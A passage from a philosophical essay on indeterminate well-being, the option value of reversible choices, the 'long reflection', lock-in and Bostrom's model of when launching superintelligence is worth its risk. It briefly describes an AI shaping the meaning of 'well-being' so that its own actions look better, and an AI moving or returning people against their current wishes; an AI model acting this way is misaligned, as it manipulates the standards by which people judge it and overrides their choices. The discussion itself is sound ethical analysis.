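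Part of his evidence is that the people best placed to judge usually want more. In a study he cites of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8 percent would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. He also compares us to a tribe that has never left its valley, arguing that the range of possible posthuman lives is so much larger than the range of human ones that it would be odd if the human range already included all the best lives.

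Bostrom leaves open whether every pair of lives can be compared, because his argument only needs some pairs to be comparable. His 170-year-old has gained happiness without losing friends or control of her life, so her case is closer to (100, 100) than to (100, 10), and the clear-region rule would allow her life. He thinks a person is most likely to remain herself if she gains capacities gradually and by choice, and keeps her old capacities and many of her relationships. These conditions exclude much of what makes Alpha's choice hard. The comparison with the valley gives weaker support to lives that involve a trade, because a vast range of new lives probably includes many that no fact makes better or worse than ours.

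He also considers the objection that "better" and "worse" make sense only within a way of life. Just as a clover would not be better off as a rhododendron, a human might not be better off as a posthuman. He replies that people, unlike plants, have interests beyond flourishing as members of their kind, including an interest in what they would want under suitable conditions. He accepts that some commitments could make becoming posthuman bad for a particular person. A man might be so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, and she might deeply wish him to stay human.

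Nicholas Agar thinks that radical enhancement would make most of us worse off by human standards. Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar welcomes improvements up to roughly the best that humans can now achieve, but opposes those that go far beyond it. Agar believes that members of one species can properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. Radical enhancement might serve some human values, such as long life, but harm others. People who could live for many centuries might become more afraid of death and less attached to the people and causes they love now. Agar can accept that posthumans would be content with the result, because he is asking what *we* would lose.

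That loss is very like Alpha's, and it gives the status quo a role, since we judge the new life by the values we have before we enter it. But Agar's verdict applies to her only if human values uniformly give happiness a weight below 0.44. Blackford doubts that they are so uniform. He thinks that beyond a certain minimum, people differ a great deal in what they value, and that it may be just as human to resent our limits as to cherish them. If he is right, Agar has described one of several reasonable ways to weigh the losses against the gains. Blackford still thinks we have to choose by our current values, but he recommends making radical changes in small steps.

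A more sweeping objection is that a posthuman good can't be compared with ours. Promising that posthumans will be better off requires a standard of value that holds for both them and us, and critics deny that Bostrom has one. On this view, the promise is unintelligible and so gives us no reason to become posthuman. We would have no weights to apply, not even a range of them as in Alpha's case. The objection is too strong for Bostrom's nearer examples, because we know what it would mean to be healthy at 120 and why someone would want it. It is more plausible for beings whose minds have little in common with ours. Even then, it gives us no reason to call their lives worse, and someone who wants to keep people human would still need an argument like Cohen's.

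The remaining possibility is that we can't *know* in advance. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) defines posthumans as descendants of us or our technology that no longer depend on human society to function. Roden points out that some might lose one central capacity and gain another, which makes them closer to Alpha's case than Bostrom's posthumans are. For example, a group that shared thoughts directly, without language, might lose the ability to hold beliefs that we could put into sentences. Roden argues that we can't predict what such beings will be like until the process that creates them is complete, but he sees no reason to think they would be impossible to understand or evaluate once they exist.

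Roden therefore concludes that we have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves, since we have a duty to assess the results of our technology and can assess posthumans only by meeting them. Like Sunstein, he thinks that a strict precautionary rule would forbid almost every option, including giving a technology up. But his advice is risky because posthumans, by his own definition, would be able to manage without us, so we might learn that creating them was a mistake only when we could no longer correct it. Roden could answer that the separation may happen by degrees, with some beings able to talk to both sides.

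Roden also describes minds with no sense of self, which might be unable to experience their lives as going better or worse for them. We might learn everything about how such a mind works by meeting one and still not know whether Alpha would be better off as one.

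## What reversibility is worth when there may be nothing to find out

Roden's advice to learn about posthumans by meeting them would be much safer if people could undo the result. Likewise, if Alpha could try the simulation for a year and then come home, an AI that offered it to her would seem to be taking a much smaller risk with her life. Economists explained in the 1970s why being able to reverse a choice is valuable, but their explanation depends on people learning something before they decide whether to reverse it. If no fact makes one of Alpha's two lives better than the other, it isn't clear what she could learn.

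### Why it can pay to wait

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. A planner who doesn't know how much people will value the forests might average the possibilities, and build if the road is worth more than that average. Henry proved that planners who reason this way destroy forests too often, even if they don't mind risk. This is because felling a forest can't be undone, while a planner who spares it can still build the road after finding out what the forest is worth.

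Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made the same argument in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out in two periods. An owner first decides whether to develop a piece of land, and any development is permanent. At the start of the second period, everyone learns what the land is worth in each condition, and an owner who has waited can then choose. The *option value* is what it is worth to keep the choice open until then:

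option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits of leaving the land alone and of developing it, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the expected benefit to an owner who will choose after learning more, and the second is the expected benefit to one who has to choose now. The first can't be smaller, because the owner can always ignore what they learn. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had used only the second.

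*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) gives an example of what people might learn. Researchers had found a wild relative of corn in a remote part of Mexico that was due for development. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back every year. A successful hybrid could save American farmers the cost of preparing and reseeding their fields, which Fisher and Krutilla very roughly put at $4 billion a year. If the development had come first, farmers might have lost the plant without knowing about it.

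### Alpha's way back in numbers

Suppose that people will eventually settle the right weight on happiness, and that it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. If Alpha moves into the simulation for good, her life will score either 46 or 64, which averages 55. If she can come back, she will stay and score 64 if the weight turns out to be 0.6, or leave and score 50 if it turns out to be 0.4. That averages 57, so being able to come back is worth 2 points.

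This leaves out the time she spends before the answer arrives. The table includes that time, since each score stands for the quality of every year she lives.

| Plan | Answer comes at once | After a fifth of her remaining life | After half of it | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home until the answer comes | 57 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 50 |
| Go now, with a way back | 57 | 56.6 | 56 | 55 |
| Go now, for good | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

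Waiting at home is better than moving permanently only if she gets the answer within about the first 29 percent of her remaining life. Moving with the option to return is at least as good as waiting, however long the answer takes. So the usual advice to delay applies mainly to moves that people can't undo.

Being able to return is also worth less if the old life has got worse in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that irreversibility is a matter of degree, since a forest that regrows after farming may look like the old one but have a different ecology. Alpha's friends may similarly have moved on while she was away. If her score for agency-and-attachment is 45 when she returns instead of 50, her old life is worth only 47 at a weight of 0.4, and the option value falls from 2 points to half a point. If she has lost 7 points of attachment, she might as well stay in the simulation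 even if she learns that the weight is 0.4.

The option value comes from the same subtraction that Armstrong proposed as an alarm for AI systems, so his method also gave a difference of 2 for these two lives. That difference measures both how much the rules disagree and how much it would be worth to learn which rule is right. If neither rule is right, the rules still disagree, but there is nothing to learn.

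### When no answer is coming

Fisher observes that a decision-maker gains nothing by waiting if she learns nothing in the meantime, and the OECD chapter makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve. If no fact settles the weight on happiness and none ever will, Alpha will know no more about it after a year in the simulation than she does now, so the extra 2 points disappear.

A way back does not keep her from falling below her present life on every weighting. It would if she could stay at a weight of 0.6, where staying scores 64, and go home at a weight of 0.4, where going home scores 50. But she has to do one or the other, and she will learn nothing that settles which. If she stays, her life scores between 46 and 64, exactly as it would without a way back.

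If she came home without having learned anything, she would also break the rule that later choices must be consistent with earlier ones. Williams considers a version in which she never makes up her mind and only keeps a record of her choices so that they don't conflict, but she still has no consistent reason to come back.

An AI that offers Alpha a way back therefore needs some other account of what the way back is for.

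### A fact that might still turn up

People could be wrong that there is no correct weight. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone will discover it in time for Alpha to use it. The option value is then a tenth of 2 points, or 0.2 points. This justifies keeping Alpha's choice reversible only if doing so sacrifices less than 0.2 points.

The value of reversibility depends on the chance of discovering which weight is correct, and only indirectly on whether one is. If Williamson is right, one weight is correct but nobody can ever know which, so Alpha is in the last column of the table. Her move might be a real mistake, but a way back would not help her because she would never find out. She therefore has no more reason to keep her options open than she would if there were no fact at all.

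*The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that humans are too flawed to make permanent decisions about powerful technology, partly because they are bad at philosophy. In the comments, a reader doubts that more thought would always help. People may want a video game for its graphics, enjoy it for its gameplay and approve of it afterwards for its story, and the reader asks whether reflection could determine which of these should count most towards the game's quality. The reply is that it plausibly could, and that people should find out for certain before they do anything irreversible. But it is hard to say when people would know for certain that a question has no answer. Centuries of failure to find one would be some evidence, but equally good evidence that the answer is very hard to find.

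Even if no single weight is correct, people can make a more modest discovery, which is that they were mistaken about which weights are admissible. Suppose someone shows that any weight below 0.45 conflicts with a judgement everyone shares about ordinary lives. The unprecedented life would then be determinately better than the present one, since it scores 50.5 at a weight of 0.45. If someone instead ruled out every weight above 0.43, the unprecedented life would be determinately worse. Philosophers make progress on such questions, and I think this is the best reason to expect that reflection could help Alpha.

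### A word that becomes more precise

The meaning of "well-being" could also change. Legislators defined "death" more precisely after medicine made it unclear, and people who live alongside simulations for a century might come to use "well-being" in a way that settles how much happiness counts toward it. If Alpha can still reverse her choice, she can then act on the new meaning.

If the AI expects the word to settle at 0.4 or 0.6 with even odds, the arithmetic again gives 57 and 55, but the 2-point difference now has a different meaning. The forest in the Paris case had its value before anyone measured it, whereas here people would be deciding how to use a word. It isn't obvious why Alpha should reorganise her life because they decided one way rather than the other. When mathematicians chose the pairing principle for infinite collections, they didn't discover that everyone who had relied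 on the other principle had been wrong.

A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares reflecting on ethics to finding the prime factors of a huge number. Even the best method might miss a factor, so its result isn't the same as the truth. Another reader answers that the number's factors don't depend on the method, whereas on some views of ethics there is no right answer beyond what the process produces. If that is true of well-being, a better process can only give Alpha a weight that she has more reason to accept as her own, because there is no independently right weight for it to get closer to.

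The AI may also influence how the word's meaning develops. If it moves millions of people into simulations, and they teach their children how to use "well-being", the word will probably come to give happiness more weight. Suppose this raises the chance that the weight settles at 0.6 from 50 to 90 percent. The average score of an irreversible move then rises from 55 to 62.2, and the value of being able to return falls from 2 points to 0.4. By moving people, the AI would make moving them look better and an exit look less necessary. A developer who wanted to rely on the word's future meaning would have to stop the AI from counting changes it had caused.

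### Waiting for Alpha to make up her mind

Alpha's future preferences are an ordinary fact about her, but she and the AI may not know them yet. A trial could help her form a settled preference, and being able to go back would let her act on it. This is a strong reason to make the choice reversible if, as Nebel suggests, a person's own attitudes partly determine which life is better for her.

But the trial may determine the preference instead of revealing it. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on how people should reflect on their values, distinguishes two possibilities. A person's ideal values may already be there for her to discover, so that she would reach the same ones each time she reflected carefully. Or she may have to create them, and then she could reach different values depending on, for example, the order in which she met the arguments or the company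 she kept while reflecting. The essay concludes that the truth is somewhere in between.

Alpha could reflect at home or in the simulation. If she would settle on a weight of 0.42 at home and 0.55 in the simulation, she has no single settled preference for the trial to uncover. She can still choose where to reflect, but that choice would largely determine the result. The essay also compares the value of getting clearer about one's values with what is lost by not acting in the meantime. For Alpha, that clarity may have little value if she can predict that she will come to prefer whichever place she reflects in.

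### Mistakes about ordinary facts

All the examples so far assume that the AI predicts exactly what Alpha's new life will contain, which no real system would do. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the simulation gives her only 70 points of happiness instead of 100. A life at (70, 10) scores between 34 and 46, so it is worse than her present life on every weighting. If she can go home when this happens, she gains between 4 and 16 points. The option to return is therefore worth between 0.8 and 3.2 points before she goes.

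This value doesn't depend on there being a correct weight, because even the lowest figure is above zero. It also doesn't depend on Alpha keeping her old values. If the simulation has raised her weight on happiness to 0.55, the disappointing life scores 43 for her, and she will still want to leave.

The economists' own example fits this reason much better than it fits the others, because people could see that perennial corn would be useful without a theory of value. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, the possibility of learning more justified extra conservation, but working out the ordinary benefits properly mattered considerably more. An AI developer might likewise protect people better by checking whether the simulation makes them happy than by waiting for philosophers to settle how much happiness counts.

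Some mistakes take a long time to appear. If the happiness fades after fifteen years, a one-year trial won't reveal this, and Alpha's home may be gone by the time it fades. Returning has to remain possible for as long as serious mistakes are likely to appear.

### Going back when she no longer wants to

A machine that could return Alpha to her old house, job and friends would make her move reversible in one sense, but it wouldn't help her if the simulation had changed her so that she would never use it. Suppose she enters with a weight of 0.42, intending only to try it, and the weight rises by 0.01 a month. At first she would rather go home. In the third month her weight passes 0.44, and after that she would rather stay. Even if the machine works for fifty years, the person who agreed to a trial had a way back for less than three months.

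Fisher and Krutilla judge irreversibility partly by whether people can make up for a decision's consequences, not only by whether they can restore what was there before. For a person whose values may change, I suggest a similar test. A move is reversible for her as long as she can return to a life nearly as good as the one she left and she still judges by roughly the values she had when she agreed to go. After that, returning is a new move that needs a new decision. Guidance that has an AI consider whether a harm is reversible should therefore specify who could reverse it and for how long.

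If her weight on happiness has risen from 0.42 to 0.55, returning is better for her by the old weight and worse by the new one, and both weights are admissible. If the AI forced her to return on behalf of her earlier self, it would therefore be pushing her a second time, with the same defect as moving her in without asking. The AI could restore her old values as well, but her gratitude afterwards would be no better as evidence than her delight in the simulation was.

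Alpha might try to solve this in advance by telling the AI to bring her home after a year, whatever she says at the time. Her instruction would give the AI a much better excuse for doing so, but the later Alpha's objection still counts, and she would have to live with the result. The instruction could justify a short visit home, during which someone asks her again, but I doubt it could justify keeping her there.

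The case for bringing her back is stronger if the new life is determinately worse. Someone at (70, 10) would prefer that life to her old one only if she gave happiness a weight above about 0.67, which is outside the admissible range. If the simulation has led her to weight happiness that heavily, she is mistaken about her own well-being, and people who bring her home aren't replacing one reasonable view with another. They would still have to explain why they may override an adult's wishes for her own good.

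### Keeping a whole society's options open

Some philosophers want to keep options open for humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, takes its time deciding what kind of future would be best. In passages quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), he guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on this before making major irreversible changes. William MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

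MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a society that is "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". It is an intermediate stage, like a good education for a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do. The essay's provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, very low risks of catastrophe, institutions that let better arguments win, and a wide variety of futures that remain possible. The long reflection is one form that viatopia could take.

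In Alpha's case, these proposals suggest that an AI should not move large numbers of people into unprecedented lives until society has had a chance to think. They also raise the problem of how to keep the wait from becoming permanent.

### Waiting that becomes permanent

*Lock-in* is the point at which a society can no longer realistically change some feature of itself. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes how it could happen gradually. A government that can keep power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and those to secure forty. He thinks people could use the same process for good. The country that leads in AI could pause development for one month, then extend the pause if its leaders needed more time. A convention could write a constitution that lasted one year and then replace it. A commenter objects that a series of constitutions, each lasting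 longer than the one before, also describes a world gradually sliding into lock-in.

In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) makes a more general objection to the proposal that humanity should put off ambitious and possibly irreversible projects. He argues that many small choices regularly add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. To prevent such changes for centuries, he thinks, a society would need something like a world government. People would get used to living without change and come to think it ideal, and if a small group could veto any proposal to end the arrangement, it might last forever.

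A reader of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that a society could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse. Another comment points out that almost any change short of extinction can be reversed if a society is willing to give up enough. So somebody has to decide how much is too much to give up. Alpha's case suggests where to set that limit. A way back stops being useful once returning would mean a bigger loss than the mistake it was meant to correct, which was 4 points in her case.

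A long pause might also damage people's ability to think. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war, trade and economic growth have rewarded people for understanding the world. Without them, ideas might spread because people enjoy believing them or win approval for it. The essay assumes a harsher ban on growth than MacAskill clearly intended, but the worry matters for option value, because unreliable answers are worth much less. If society's verdict on the weight is right only 80 percent of the time, the value of Alpha's way back falls from 2 points to 0.2. Below about 78 percent it falls to zero, because she would do just as well ignoring the verdict.

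It is also unclear who may decide that everyone should wait. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill's view that society can shape its values now but will find this harder later. The critic complains that MacAskill and the movement around him have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without asking for its consent. She would have the same complaint about an AI company that kept Alpha at home for the sake of a long reflection.

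### Whether reflection would reach an answer

Ord allows for three outcomes of reflection. People might find the true answer, if moral questions have one, or an answer they would converge on after ideal reflection. If even convergence is impossible, he would look for the best possible conciliation between the remaining views. Only a true answer gives reflection the kind of value that Arrow and Fisher described. Convergence would be more like making the word "well-being" precise, and its authority would depend on how people had reached it. Conciliation wouldn't determine which life is better, though it might help people live together.

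Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to expect disagreement. People with different values now agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology improves, lives designed for pleasure will diverge from lives designed to satisfy preferences. People may also alter their own minds, or rely on AI advisers trained in different ways. If there are no moral facts independent of what people value, Forethought sees no reason to expect everyone to end up weighing goods against each other in the same way. Even if there are such facts, people might learn them and not care enough to act on them.

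"Near-best" is therefore a problem for viatopia. Suppose the best available futures are one where everyone lives at (100, 10) and one where everyone lives at (10, 100). Neither life is better on every weighting, so there is no fact about which future a society should be on track for. The society could still avoid futures that are bad on every weighting, which may be more urgent.

Forethought suggests that groups that still disagree could trade. For example, people with common-sense values could get the Milky Way and total utilitarians could get the other galaxies. For lives like Alpha's, a trade would mean that some people live in simulations and others live outside them. Nobody would have to find the right weight, but people would still need to be able to choose where they live.

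The best reason for a society to wait may be to learn what is possible, more than to find moral answers. In a reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explains that his long reflection also includes learning the limits of what is possible and the trade-offs along each route. For Alpha, the most useful discovery might be that engineers can build a life at (100, 100). If there is a one in ten chance of this, and she has moved to (100, 10) but can still leave, the chance is worth between 3.6 and 5.4 points to her, because the new life is at least 36 points better on every weighting. That is more than she could gain from learning the correct weight, and she would gain it even if no correct weight exists.

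## What it costs to stop at the boundary

Alpha can wait for a life at (100, 100) only if she is still alive when engineers build it, and many people will die before then. The clear-region rule can therefore have an *opportunity cost*, the benefits people give up when an AI does not take an option. The best-developed argument about this kind of loss concerns the larger decision of whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Its figures also help show how much of what people hope to gain from AI lies inside the clear region.

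### Deaths while people wait

The argument comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should accept a delay of ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. But people alive today can't wait that long, and anyone who cares mainly about them has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty of old age.

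He thought it was not obvious how much people would gain from astronomical wealth, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. The enormous gains he could imagine came from greatly expanded minds and perhaps billions of years of experience, and such lives would be unprecedented.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the people alive today, and his argument relies on much less exotic benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on building superintelligence, argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day. He compares AI development to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because the patient may die on the operating table but will die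 soon without the operation.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. He assumes that a successful launch would end ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

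(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At a risk of 97 percent, there is a 3 percent chance of 1,400 more years and a 97 percent chance of none, which averages 42 more years.

The quality of life might change too. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be its quality before and after the launch, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly risk of death. A person with a constant yearly risk *m* lives another 1/*m* years on average. Without a launch she therefore gets *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years, and with one she gets (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching gives her more when

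*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

| Life expectancy after launch | Quality compared with today | Launching is better below a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Ten times as good | 99.7% |
| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 98.6% |
| 1,400 years | The same | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years | A twentieth as good (illustration) | 42.9% |
| 1,400 years | A fiftieth as good (illustration) | No risk is acceptable |
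| 60 years | Twice as good | 66.7% |
| 60 years | The same | 33.3% |

Bostrom's paper has no rows for a worse life, so the two illustrations come from applying his formula. The gain disappears once later life is a thirty-fifth as good as today's, because it lasts 35 times as long.

The 97 percent figure applies only if the sole alternative is never to launch. If people can wait for safety research, the acceptable risk is much lower. Suppose that a launch today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In Bostrom's model, it is then best to wait 9.4 years, until the risk is about 19 percent. By that point, another year of research would save about as many people as would be lost by waiting, since 2.5 percent of the population dies in a year. If the risk starts at 1 percent, it is best in the model to launch immediately.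 In a more detailed version, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so Bostrom suggests moving quickly until it exists and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

Other models justify less risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised to find that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that selfish actors would accept more.

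### Which of the gains are clear

The cures Bostrom describes are clear gains. He imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease has destroyed, and killing every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy. A patient who recovers her memory and goes home to her family has a better life on every admissible weighting. Bostrom mentions mind uploading as a more radical possibility, but says his argument doesn't need it.

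The row for 60 years at unchanged quality comes closest to including only gains of this kind. Everyone gets 20 more years of a life much like the one they have, and launching is worthwhile on average at any risk below a third. That is still a very high risk, so the argument holds even without the exotic benefits. Most of the difference between 33 and 97 percent comes from the further 1,340 years.

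Indeterminacy about the quality of those years makes little difference to the threshold. Suppose everyone would spend them in the unprecedented life, which scores between 46 and 64, against 50 for the present one. If we treat these scores as quality weights, with zero for a life no better than death, the threshold lies between 96.9 and 97.8 percent. The weight on happiness hardly matters because one life lasts 35 times as long as the other. The threshold would fall to 43 percent only if the admissible answers about quality went as low as a twentieth of today's.

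The calculation depends much more on whether each extra century counts as much as the years people have now.

### Is a 1,400-year life in the clear region?

Bostrom discusses the "full cup" view, that a person is like a cup that about seventy years can fill. On this view, dying at 40 is bad, but living far beyond 70 adds little. He thinks much of the view's appeal comes from confusing age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing powers. Healthy people with healthy friends might have every reason to want an eighth decade, or an eightieth. He also returns to the study of very old hospital patients who would give up little of their remaining time for excellent health. When asked again a year later, the survivors would give up even less.

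Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to end ageing, had made a similar case in the lead essay of a debate on life extension. He calls ageing a scourge that takes more healthy years from more people than anything else, and regards accepting it as discrimination against the old. Another piece in the same debate, Cato Unbound's *Eros and Thanatos* (2007), raises the prospect of living under self-preoccupied baby-boomers forever. That would give other people a reason to object to long lives, but it wouldn't show that a long life is bad for the person who lives it.

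The patients' answers are good evidence about an extra year at 85, but much weaker evidence about an extra year at 850, by which time a person may have outlived every interest and forgotten most of the people she once loved. But nobody would have to accept 1,400 years in advance. If people needed to renew their treatment every ten years, each renewal would be a choice between another healthy decade and growing old. At 80, the healthy decade is plainly better, and it probably still is at 150. Gains of this kind also add up to an overall gain, unlike the pairs of moves that left Alpha worse off.

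The series may still leave the clear region at some point. After nine centuries a person may have changed so much that, as with the man who enters the Cabinet, there is no fact about whether she is the person who began the treatment. The later years might then be good without being good for *her*. A 1,400-year life seems to begin well inside the clear region and continue beyond what our judgements about ordinary lives cover.

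We can estimate how much this matters by counting only the next 40 years. With Bostrom's mortality rates, a person would live through an average of about 25 of those years without superintelligence and about 39 with it. Launching would then be better than never launching at any risk below about 36 percent. If it is indeterminate whether later years count, a launch with a 30 percent risk is still better whether or not they do, while one with a 60 percent risk is better only if they do. The second launch therefore has no determinate advantage, even though it would give people an average of 560 more years.

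Bostrom has a less drastic way to give later years less weight. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and he borrows a formula from health economics in which each added year is worth a little less than the one before. In his simple model, the formula would make 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times, and the threshold would fall only to 93 percent. But economists fitted the formula to choices about ordinary lifespans, and another curve could match it closely up to 100 years and be almost flat by 500.

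### What people want besides more years

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people value years in the way the model assumes. If someone asked them what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent or 1 percent. He also complains that Bostrom puts people's well-being ahead of their preferences and ignores their concern for future generations.

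That is partly unfair to Bostrom, who has a section on people's concern for their relatives. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents'. But this doesn't cover many people's wish that humanity should continue. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit adds that people may want to live in a world they understand. Another commenter thinks many would find the social change superintelligence would bring almost as repellent as the end of humanity.

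These preferences affect where the clear region ends as well as how much risk people should run. A patient who is cured of cancer in a society that superintelligence has made unintelligible to her gets a clear benefit together with an unclear one. Someone who counts only her added years will call the combination a clear gain. But if understanding her surroundings is part of what makes her life go well, there may be no fact about whether it is better for her than a shorter life in a familiar world.

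Some commenters object that the model leaves out results worse than death. For example, the people who control a superintelligence might use it to rule over everyone else permanently. Bostrom gives life after a successful launch a positive quality and treats failure as death. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as today's life is good, launching would be better only if the risk of failure were below about 49 percent. Bostrom points out that the model could also be too pessimistic, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

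Häggström's most important objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. The formula doesn't take into account whether people have agreed to the risk. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom's comparison with surgery seems to support Häggström, since surgeons don't usually operate on patients who refuse.

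Bostrom's paper considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations and digital minds for other work. He states that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. In the working paper, he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The version posted on a forum, also called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says only that this is "plausible", and an opening note recommends not fixating on the specific numbers. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while readers act on them. Bostrom replies in the forum discussion that he wouldn't defend this perspective as the correct one, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

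With these limits, the model is a good answer to the narrow question of how many quality-adjusted years existing people can expect. It doesn't settle whether anyone may take the gamble on their behalf.

### What an AI gives up by staying inside

An AI that follows the clear-region rule can still develop all the cures that a country would give up by refusing to build superintelligence, and it can offer them to everyone. Most of the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites are therefore not a result of the rule. People lose something under the rule only when they miss a benefit because the AI won't take them outside the region.

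If the AI gives Alpha the ordinary improvement but refuses her the simulation, she doesn't determinately lose anything, because no fact makes the simulation better. So anyone who uses indeterminacy to excuse moving people into unprecedented lives must accept that it equally excuses leaving them out. Neither side may conclude that its choice involves no loss, which was the mistake in the no-loss argument, or present the unclear gains as a known loss under the other's policy. If the AI stops at the boundary, people determinately lose only the clear benefits they can't get without crossing it.

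Such benefits could be large if uploading were the only way to save someone. Suppose Alpha has 40 years left at home, and the simulation would give her more. If years simply add up, the simulation is better on every weighting once it lasts longer than about 43.5 years, since its lowest score is 46 and her present life scores 50. A strict clear-region rule based only on the kind of life on offer would still rule this out. That is a very strong reason to relax the rule and allow any change that is determinately better for the person.

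The people who are worst off would also lose the most under the strict rule. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Similarly, someone at (20, 20) would gain between 26 and 44 points from the unprecedented life. If the AI can't help her in any ordinary way, refusing to move her just deprives her of that gain.

Even under the relaxed rule, an AI can miss a gain to a group. Suppose an AI could move Alpha from (50, 50) to (100, 10) and Beth from (50, 50) to (10, 100). No fact would make either woman better off, but their combined score would rise from 100 to 110 on every weighting. If the AI leaves them where they are, they miss out on those 10 points between them, although nobody can say which of them would have gained.

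A coin toss between the two strange lives would have a similar effect for Alpha alone, giving her an average score of 55 at every weight. She might still end up at 46, and the AI would be wrong to toss the coin without asking her. Still, the example shows that gains can be determinate for a group, or on average, even when they aren't for any one person in any one outcome. The gain from crossing disappears again if the AI can offer ordinary improvements, since two of those add up to at least 117.6.

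The rule can also lead to deaths through false alarms. Suppose a treatment for ageing would prevent a tenth of all deaths, and an AI holds it back for thirty days while people check whether it would take patients outside the clear region. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the delay would lead to about 510,000 preventable deaths. An AI should therefore stop much more readily for a simulation that replaces someone's friends than for a drug that lets her keep them.

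Some people think caution about AI can't be separated from these medical losses. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends faster development mainly for its benefits to people alive today. The essay accepts a year's delay if it cuts the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but rejects a decade's delay for a single point. At Bostrom's death rate, about 62 million people die in a year and 620 million in a decade, while cutting the risk by one point would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people alive. The essay's own estimate for a decade is nearly a billion deaths, which is rather high, but the comparison holds with either figure.

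In the comments, a reader suggests speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slowing down general language models. The reply is that medicine needs much more than research. Extra spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners everywhere, because hospitals also needed an industry to supply liquid helium. General-purpose AI could help build such industries, but the abilities that would let it do so also make it dangerous.

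If that is right, clear medical gains may require a very capable AI, but the AI doesn't have to use all its capabilities. An AI that learns how to repair a brain may also learn how to put one into permanent bliss, and it can still offer only the repair. It is harder to separate the two when the industries that deliver the cure also transform how everyone lives, because then nobody can accept the clear benefit without the unclear one.

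### How far a familiar utopia might fall short

A critic of the clear-region rule could accept all this and still say that the rule is not ambitious enough. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) imagines a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to live almost as they like, and safe from war and environmental destruction. In an essay written with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that even this future might have only a small fraction of the value of the best ones. If so, an AI that never went beyond pleasant and familiar lives could forgo almost all of that value without anyone in that society ever noticing.

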